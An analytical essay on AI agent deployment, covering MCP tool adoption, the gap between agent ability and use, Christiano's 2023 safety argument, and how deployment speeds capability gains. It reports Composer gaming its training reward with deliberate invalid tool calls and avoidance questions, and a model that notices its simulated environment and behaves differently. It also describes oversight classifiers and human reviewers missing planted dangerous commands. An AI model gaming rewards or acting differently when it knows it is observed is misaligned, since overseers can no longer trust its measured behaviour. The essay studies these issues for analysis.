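An agent can't report how many customers signed up last week until someone connects it to the company's database, however good its model is. The connection lets the agent do something new for that company, so it seems odd to call this only faster deployment.

One way to test whether a connection adds a new skill is to give the best existing system the same access by another route, such as a copy of the database. If it can then answer the question, the skill already existed, and the connection has added an affordance, something the deployed system can reach or act on. Stein similarly distinguishes an agent's "action space", the set of actions its tools allow, from its ability to pursue complex goals, which depends on the model and its memory.

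The definition of frontier capability dates each task by when an AI system could first do it. It makes more sense to define a task as a kind of work, such as answering questions by querying a sales database, than to treat each database as a separate task. Otherwise, counting this company's customers would be a new frontier capability, because no system could do it before. Every new business customer of an AI provider would then advance the frontier, and the term could no longer separate better AI from more widely used AI.

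Orosz and Nilsson report a harder case, in which an engineer at an electric aviation company was building an MCP server for Siemens Polarion, an older system that stores the company's aircraft requirements. Getting documents out of Polarion had always been difficult, so the server may have let an AI system work with them directly for the first time. Models could already read technical requirements that someone pasted in, so this too is mainly a new affordance. The difficult part was the code that extracts the documents, which the company would have needed even without MCP.

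Access does create a new capability when no available system could do that kind of work by any other route at a realistic cost. This may happen when a job involves too much data or too many steps for a person to copy by hand and nobody has built a connector, or when a program can't be accessed any other way. For example, ServiceNow's drag-and-drop workflow editor has operations that its public API does not expose, so Bechard and colleagues' terminal agents had no reliable way to use them. Browser agents can already operate the editor, so an MCP server for it would only provide a cheaper route. If browser agents did not exist, the first such server would have created a new capability.

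Combining several kinds of access might also let agents do more than any one kind allows. An Opus 4.6 agent with both a terminal and a browser completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, compared with 79.1% for the terminal alone and 77.6% for the browser alone. The difference is small enough to be partly chance, and Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the same combination.

Even where a connection makes new work possible, MCP's contribution is only the time it saved. OpenAI had offered a standard way for models to call developers' tools since 2023, so a determined company could have built the connection itself.

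An affordance can matter even when it adds no skill. A model that can already fill in a payment form can't move money until someone connects it to a bank account.

### Tools published, downloaded and used

The number of published tools measures supply. Stein counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers by February 2026, up from about 4,900 tools in January 2025. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, reports 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. The difference between the two counts doesn't measure growth over those three months, because Stein searched GitHub and one registry and removed servers with no GitHub stars or no clearly defined tools, while Cohere combined seven directories.

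Cohere also compared the tools with a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a listed task from start to finish. Many of the others handle a smaller piece of a task or help agents run. Cohere found no matching tools for 419 of 923 occupations.

Lowin told Orosz and Nilsson that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use, while many others get almost none. Most of the use Prefect sees is of servers that companies build for their own staff and never publish. Counts of public tools therefore include many that hardly anyone uses and leave out much of what people do use.

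Downloads are a closer measure of use than the number of servers. Stein could match 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records. Monthly downloads of those servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. About 90% of the downloads were for servers that mainly support software development and other IT work.

Stein then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the starting share as 24%. Most of the rise came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Action tools made up only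 36% of published tools, far below their share of downloads.

The 65% is a share of installed tools, and the corresponding share of tool calls is unknown. Stein counts each download of a server as a use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 20 action tools, one download adds 20 uses, even if the agent only opens a page and reads it. An automated system that reinstalls the server on each new machine adds more. Someone who uses a ready-made connector inside a chatbot adds none, because there is nothing to download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

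Anthropic's December 2025 figure of more than 97 million downloads a month is for the software kits that developers use to build MCP clients and servers, so it isn't comparable with Stein's.

Tool-call records are the most direct evidence of MCP use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. Resend, an email service for developers, passed a million MCP calls in a month, and the hosting company Railway reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500% from July to August.

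The Foundation, which oversees MCP and promotes its adoption, gives no absolute number for ChatGPT, and a 98-fold rise could have started from a low base. The calls more than doubled in August, so in July they were less than 49 times January's level. Most of the multiplication therefore came before the stateless revision could have affected them. OpenAI was also expanding MCP support in ChatGPT around the time of the revision, so it is hard to say what caused the August jump.

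Tool calls can also grow faster than the number of users or tasks. The Foundation gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to prepare for a meeting. That one request may lead to separate calls to a calendar, Slack, email and Google Drive. If ChatGPT used to check only the calendar, the number of calls has quadrupled for the same task.

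## The gap between what agents can do and what they are used for

The deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy models can handle and the autonomy people give them. Downloads and tool calls show that people use agents more than before, but they don't measure this gap. If it is wide, agents could take over much more work within months, even without better models.

### How long Claude Code works alone

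Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how long Claude Code's turns last. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

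Turn lengths rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasons that they would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on what models can do. It suggests several other causes, including users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. On this reading, the models could already have worked alone for longer, but users were slow to let them. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide further evidence. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

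Neither observation separates unused ability from new ability. The product improvements in Anthropic's explanation may have added abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. Staff also had good reason to step in less if the agent was succeeding twice as often, and the earlier version may have needed all 5.4 interventions.

Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers measure different things. An agent that finishes a five-hour human task in 40 minutes has used all the ability that METR measured, but it appears in the records as a 40-minute turn.

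Speed also distorts turn length as a measure of autonomy. Anthropic offers a mode of Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast as usual, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes, with no loss of autonomy. Running subagents in parallel shortens turns too.

From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work, and that the mix of sessions changed as the user base doubled by mid-February. Suppose one turn in a thousand lasts more than 45 minutes, and new users then double the total number of turns without adding any that long. Only one turn in two thousand is now that long, so the 99.9th percentile falls even though the original users have kept their habits. The median could likewise have stayed stable while experienced users' turns lengthened, if beginners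 kept arriving.

Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, describes a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. This is closer to what Anthropic would expect if better models drove autonomy, but a single rise coinciding with a release is weak evidence.

### The same models in different hands

Comparing people who have the same models at the same time avoids most of these problems. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of people who use OpenAI's products. The table shows how many of each group's active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, and how much of the group's output came from Codex instead of ChatGPT.

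| Group | Users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that the three groups would look alike if adoption depended only on what the model can do. They suggest that the differences come from access to relevant files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and the means to review what an agent produces.

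Companies also differ. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers that generate the most tokens per user with the middle 10%. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June, though both had access to the same models. Tokens are a rough measure, since a long answer can be worth less than a short one.

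OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* goes further and treats the gap between typical and heavy users as a practical measure of the overhang. This probably overstates the overhang. OpenAI's staff face no limits on use, know the models well and do much of the kind of work that agents do best. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may have little work to give an agent, and so no gap to close. Estimates for whole occupations have a similar weakness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* reports that observed use of Claude falls well short of its theoretical reach in nearly every occupational group. But the theoretical figure counts tasks that a language model could speed up, which is a much easier standard than tasks it could do alone.

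How much autonomy an agent can handle also depends on who directs it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude typically took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert.

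Only 15% of novice sessions reached verified success, meaning a successful result with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An agent that works from a vague request may go wrong sooner, and letting it run longer would not fix that. The missing seven actions are therefore not necessarily autonomy that novices leave unused, and no single figure for the overhang can apply to everyone.

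People are also giving agents larger tasks. Anthropic estimates that the work in an average April session would have cost 27% more on a freelance marketplace than the work in an average October session. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues report that this share had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. The share includes requests the agent failed to complete, and a language model estimated the hours. Both companies also released better models during these months, so the increase reflects both new abilities and greater use of existing ones.

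The heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which takes at least three agents working at once. Turn lengths don't measure growth in the number of agents running at once. The Claude Code figures also leave out sessions without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents presumably have the most autonomy in those sessions.

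### Who holds agents back

Users, the product and the model all limit what an agent does alone. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In the February study, newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

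Claude also stops itself, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The most common reason it stopped, in 35% of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In 12% of cases, it needed a password, token or other access. Such access is an affordance, so a more capable model would still lack it.

Anthropic removed one of these limits in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each action in new sessions on most subscription plans. Instead, a separate automated classifier reviews every tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced it would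 extend the same default to most of its other Claude apps.

By then, many users had already stopped supervising closely. They approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Permission settings had therefore made the gap look wider than it was, since an agent whose requests are nearly always approved works with little oversight. But users still rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

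The new default clearly speeds deployment, because it lets the same models do more unsupervised work. Anthropic reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. These people chose auto mode themselves and may already have been heavier users, so the figure doesn't measure how much the setting added.

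### Christiano's case for neutrality

The question of whether it is wise to close gaps like this quickly is not new. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that speeding up agents built from existing language models was roughly neutral for safety. He was defending the publication of research on what agents can do, even though competitors might use it to build better agents. The overhang in his argument consists of abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of existing models, whereas the deployment overhang Anthropic describes consists of abilities that people could use now but don't.

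Christiano's first reason was that companies would eventually make the improvements they were neglecting. They were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a small additional investment could suddenly make AI much more powerful. He called this "dry tinder". Once the commercial incentive grew, companies would rush to make all the easy improvements, so making some of them earlier would leave fewer for later, when AI would be more dangerous. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a similar account of the early web, which spread quickly because many homes and offices already had computers and modems.

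Christiano's second reason was that such agents are easier to oversee than larger models. An early agent like AutoGPT pursued a goal through steps that a person could read. At each step, the model chose what it predicted a person would consider sensible, so even a model of that time would avoid plans people would find unacceptable. A good harness also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thought a weaker model was less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims.

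He also thought successful agents would attract more investment to AI in general and leave less time to prepare for its risks. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up as a way to improve safety.

### The value of a later day

Christiano put rough numbers on the first reason. Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now. Society loses a day of preparation, but because the work has used up some easy improvements, later progress is slower and returns part of that day. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

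net value = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and v was about 2. The half day regained later would then be worth a full day now, cancelling the loss. He expected later days to be worth more because researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments respond mainly to abilities they can already see.

He considered values of r from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. The table shows the net value, measured in present days, for that range and for three values of v.

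| Days returned (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With his v of 2, the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. Acceleration breaks even at r = 1/v. It is harmful across his whole range if later days are worth no more than present ones, and it is harmful regardless of their value if nothing comes back.

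The return also depends on how neglected the work is. Christiano reasoned that r must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day makes everything arrive a day sooner. Areas with little investment should have an r above zero, because they have easy improvements to use up and can expand quickly later, while heavily funded areas should have an r below zero. A negative r means that progress now also speeds up later progress. With an r of −0.2 and a v of 2, the loss would be 1.4 days.

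### Two replies from 2023

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disputed the claim that better agents would be easier to oversee. He expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding the model for the outcome of a whole task instead of having programmers divide the task into readable steps. Such a model would do more of its planning internally, where nobody could inspect it. Habryka considered this one of the least safe ways to build AI. He still thought publishing information about models' abilities was good overall.

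Christiano replied that models performed best when they imitated human reasoning and used tools as people do. He predicted that written reasoning and tools would help models more and more. He gave a 50% chance that dividing a task among separate contexts, as subagents do, would help about as much as written reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end training would add only a marginal improvement.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought the main question was what would have happened anyway. His example was ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator had told it to destroy humanity. If people were about to build it regardless, he thought testing something similar in a controlled setting first was clearly useful, but building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried was probably a bad idea. His point also applies to the arithmetic, because the formula assumes that the work brought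 progress forward by a day. If a competitor was about to publish the same harness, the work brought progress forward by almost no time, so there is almost none to lose or win back.

Wentworth admitted that nobody knows in advance what others will try. He added that if every company builds something because it expects the others to, each can truthfully say that someone else would have built it anyway. He thought this did not apply to ChaosGPT, because somebody was going to build it whatever the large companies did.

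### The overhang as a danger in itself

Christiano treated an overhang as a reason to improve agents sooner. In 2025, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, used the same idea to argue against racing to build new models. In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, he points out that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after OpenAI released it. Companies put far more effort into their next models than into understanding older ones, so each generation is released with undiscovered abilities.

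This matters for safety rules that require a company to stop or add protections once a model reaches a certain ability in testing. If testers have drawn out only part of what a model can do, the model may already be well past the limit when it first appears to reach it. Alfour adds that people tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist. Looking for them is also risky, because techniques that get more out of an old model will probably work on a new one.

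Several replies to his post dispute the size of the overhang. One argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, has already brought out much of the easily reached capability, at least on the kinds of tasks used in training. Using far more computing power on each task might show what models will be able to do 6 to 12 months later, but it would cost too much to be practical. Another reply notes that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a shell, compared with 74% in a fuller setup, and argues that waiting six months for a better model may help as much as a much better harness.

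These replies are more convincing for coding than for other work. In an experiment where Claude ran a small shop, Anthropic attributed many of Claude's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and business tools that were easier to use. Alfour replied to his critics that the overhang had grown in some ways and shrunk in others, and that people consistently underestimate it. The claim that people underestimate it is hard to test, because today's results don't show abilities that no one has discovered.

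The two overhangs can also move in opposite directions. When someone finds a way to make an old model do something new, the elicitation gap narrows, but the deployment overhang widens until people start to use the new ability.

### What has happened since 2023

Habryka was right about how developers would train agents. OpenAI lists advances in reinforcement learning among the main reasons agents can now do more office work. A reply to Alfour says that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its original training. In METR's earlier experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's additional training helped far more than METR's own work on prompts and tools. Christiano's guess that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference turned out to be wrong.

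His prediction about tools has held up better. Agents still act mostly through things made for people, such as shell commands, files and web pages. Software can check these actions one at a time. In one case at Anthropic, auto mode flagged commands that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Subagents have had mixed results, helping on ProgramBench only when their roles matched the task.

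Readable steps are useful only if someone reads them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission request was secretly replaced with a dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the decline over a session suggests that people also pay less attention as they receive more requests.

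A command can be easy to read without showing why the model chose it, so Habryka's worry about planning that nobody can see remains. The safety advantage Christiano saw in agents now depends less on how they reason and more on the checks around them.

The investment Christiano expected has also arrived. Weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now develop agents as major products. On the most studied coding tasks, competent harnesses often differ by only a few points, which suggests that developers have already made many of the easy improvements. By his reasoning, further work on coding harnesses should now return less time later. If r has fallen to 0.2, for example, the net value is −0.6 days with his v of 2, and a later day would have to be worth five present days for the work to break even. Nobody has measured r, but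 the case for neutrality is weaker for coding harnesses now than it was in 2023. That case may still hold for kinds of work where few people have tried to build good agents.

Nobody can observe whether faster work on agents in 2023 would have slowed progress later. If most of the later gains came from reinforcement learning, better harnesses could not have produced those gains earlier. Each day gained by the early work would then have led to less than half a day of delay later, though the early work may not have brought progress forward by much.

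The deployment overhang shows no similar sign of running out. Typical companies fell further behind the leading ones in the first half of 2026, even though both had access to the same models. Some of the gap comes from differences in the work they do, and some from missing connections, cautious settings and unfamiliarity, which can all change much faster than an AI company can train a new model.

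## How wider deployment leads to more capable models

When more people use an agent, its developer may be able to build a stronger model sooner. The developer can train the next model inside the product's harness, learn from users' reactions, spend the revenue on computing power, or use agents for AI research. Faster deployment can then speed up capability gains, after a delay of hours to years.

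### Training in the product's harness

Cursor, the company behind the harness of the same name, describes this kind of training in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It started with Kimi K2.5, another developer's open-weight model, and trained it further on a large collection of code. It then used reinforcement learning, which worked as follows:

1. The system picks a coding task from a set that reflects what users most often ask for.
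2. The model attempts the task several times in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same kinds of tools as in the product.
3. The system scores each attempt for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

To keep the simulation realistic, Cursor runs a copy of its product's servers for training. It makes a few deliberate changes, such as rejecting badly formed tool calls more strictly.

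Training like this can move some of the harness's work into the model. In a long session, the model has to replace old history with a summary. Cursor's training links several context windows through summaries the model writes, and the final score applies to the summaries as well as the code. If a summary omits a requirement and the task fails, the model becomes less likely to write that kind of summary. Cursor found that this method consistently produced fewer errors than a separate summarizing prompt and used far fewer tokens.

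The table compares Composer 2 with the model it started from and with GPT-5.4. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions.

| Model and test | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, its developer's own results | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2, Cursor's harness | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
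| GPT-5.4, Cursor's harness | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 did in Cursor's harness, but less than a point higher than the score Kimi's developer reported. Much of the training's benefit on this benchmark may have come from adapting the model to Cursor's harness. The Terminal-Bench gain is harder to explain this way, since Composer 2 beat the developer's figure by almost 11 points. None of these numbers isolates the effect of training in the harness, because the additional training on code also helped.

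Training also raised the best result from several attempts at each task, so Composer 2 gained new abilities as well as becoming more reliable at what Kimi K2.5 could already do. GPT-5.4 still scored higher on all three benchmarks, but Composer 2 was much cheaper to run than the leading models, so it mainly raised what agents can do at a low price. Cursor used the same method for Composer 2.5, which ranked third on a coding-agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and first on its SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA test, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. This method may therefore already produce leading systems for some kinds of work.

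In a small controlled comparison by Luo and colleagues, a system had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. The system could repair its own faulty checker as it worked. Results leveled off when the model's weights were frozen but kept improving when the weights could change too.

Much less is public about Claude Code. Anthropic has trained Claude to use its standard tools. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Claude also gains from training inside the complete harness, but this remains speculation. They add that such training could make Claude less suited to other companies' harnesses.

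Users benefit only when a new model comes out, so the delay is at least one training run plus testing. The simulation is the weak point. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake and then behaves differently than it does in the product. Training can also teach bad habits. At times Composer began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct this.

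### Learning from users

A simulated user is harder to build than a simulated computer, but developers can avoid building one by training models on real people's reactions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* shows a simple version, in which a model suggests code as a programmer types. The editor reports a success if the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. The model then trains on these reports.

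Cursor used live feedback to train its own completion model, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. According to ZenML, a company that collects case studies of AI systems in use, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), which means the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

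In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Cursor's agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result for regressions. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training works best on data from the version of the model being updated.

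To measure the benefit, Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These improvements are useful, but they concern requests that people already make, so they provide little evidence that learning from users enables an agent to do tasks that no system could do before.

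Models can also learn to get good reactions without doing good work. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, though this depends on users noticing them.

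Longer tasks will change this feedback. Most users now react to an edit within an hour, but an agent working in the background may get a reaction from its user only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues expect fewer reactions, each more informative because the user is judging a finished piece of work.

The largest developers have permission to train on some of their users' data. Under consumer terms that Anthropic introduced in August 2025, it can train on chats and Claude Code sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it. OpenAI's terms that year let it train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Both companies excluded business and API data by default. This exclusion matters for agents because organizations give agents a much larger share of their AI work than individuals do. It's also unclear from the terms how much of the permitted data the companies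 use, or whether it improves their models.

A developer can also learn from use without training on sessions directly, though this is slower. If its staff see that an agent often fails at a certain kind of repair, they can write practice tasks for the next model. Anthropic gave this kind of learning as one of its reasons for releasing Claude Code.

### Revenue that pays for compute

Customers who pay for agents help fund the chips that train later models. Todd (2026) describes this as a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026.

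Revenue from wider deployment can fund the development of more capable models, but it may not cover all of the spending. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026, the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

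Current revenue therefore can't pay for most of this computing power, but it makes investors and suppliers more willing to bet on future revenue, which can shorten the delay. New money may reach a training run within months if a company can rent existing chips, but it can take years if someone first has to build a data center.

Running agents for millions of people also takes chips that a company could otherwise use for training. If serving customers costs 70 cents per dollar of sales, for example, only 30 cents remain for training, salaries and everything else.

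The $17 billion covers all of Anthropic's products, so it is an upper limit on what coding agents earned. Even Claude Code's own revenue would overstate how much the product added to Anthropic's revenue, because some of its customers would have paid for Claude through another harness. Others may have switched from a competitor, which gives Anthropic more money to train its next model but leaves the competitor with less, so progress across the industry may not change much.

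### Agents doing AI research

Agents can also speed up research inside the company that makes them. Researchers give an agent part of the coding or testing, finish experiments sooner and use the best results in the next model. If that model is a better agent, it can take on more of the work. The cycle can be short. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart.

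OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

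OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For example, suppose agents succeeded at 23 of 100 tasks in March. If researchers then stopped delegating 50 tasks that always failed, the success rate would double to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Better models probably explain part of the reported increase, but the two figures alone can't show how much.

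Use has grown even faster than success. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on what the researchers' usage would cost at API prices. By October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at those prices, 62% more than in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Neither number measures how much of the output was useful, and some of the rise in cost may come from researchers moving to more expensive models.

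Anthropic reports a similar shift, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind the estimate.

### Whether research is getting faster

A randomized trial would avoid many of these problems, because tasks would be randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. By February 2026, newer data pointed toward a speed-up (METR, 2026), but many developers had declined to do some tasks without AI, so the data probably leave out the tasks where AI helped most. Both sets of data predate today's models.

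In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They compared how work changed at companies that had just adopted the tools with how it changed elsewhere over the same period. This design is weaker than a randomized trial because companies chose when to adopt, but the data cover 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings. Agents raised coding productivity more than the output of finished software. Reviews of the new code took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

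AI research differs from ordinary software work, and direct tests of it have their own weaknesses. In July, METR (2026) noted that most benchmarks of AI research have no human results for comparison, or only results from people who had 8 or 40 hours. Agents may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly tuned methods that leading developers use. Staff estimates of how much faster they work are not a reliable substitute for these tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey at Anthropic and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

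METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of the overall effect. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. On an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

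METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, a simple calculation suggests that AI would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, or to about 1.3 times if progress is only 1.4 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information it removed could help other developers move faster. The index measures well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower.

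### When coding becomes three times faster

Making coding much faster may speed up research by a much smaller factor. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of which go to coding. If agents make the coding three times faster, it takes 13.3 days. The other 60 days don't change, so the whole project takes 73.3 days, which is about 1.36 times faster (100/73.3).

In general, if coding takes a share *a* of the time and becomes *k* times faster,

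speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

The table applies this formula to other assumptions about the same project. The second row adds 10 days for reviewing the agents' code, the kind of extra work Chen and Stratton found.

| Assumption | Project length (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coding 3 times faster | 73.3 | 1.36 |
| Coding 3 times faster, 10 more days of review | 83.3 | 1.20 |
| Coding 10 times faster | 64.0 | 1.56 |
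| Coding takes no time | 60.0 | 1.67 |
| Coding 3 times faster, other work 1.5 times faster | 53.3 | 1.88 |

Even instant coding would not double the speed of research, because the other 60% of the time goes to other work. A modest improvement in that work does more than making coding ten times faster, so an agent that can also monitor experiments and analyze results may matter more than one that only writes better code.

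The formula assumes people do one thing at a time. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. A researcher who starts a second project while agents work on the first may get more done than the table suggests, even if each project still takes 73 days.

### Compute and judgment

Running more projects requires more chips. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and agents help its researchers prepare 200, half of them have to wait. OpenAI's earlier report with the same title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), identifies compute as a limit that may become more important as others ease. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

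A survey in the November report suggests that researchers feel this limit. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the 101 respondents said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. They were less willing to lose compute, presumably because agents can do some of a colleague's work but cannot replace chips. The question was hypothetical, however, and people who had never worked without half their team may have misjudged what they could give up.

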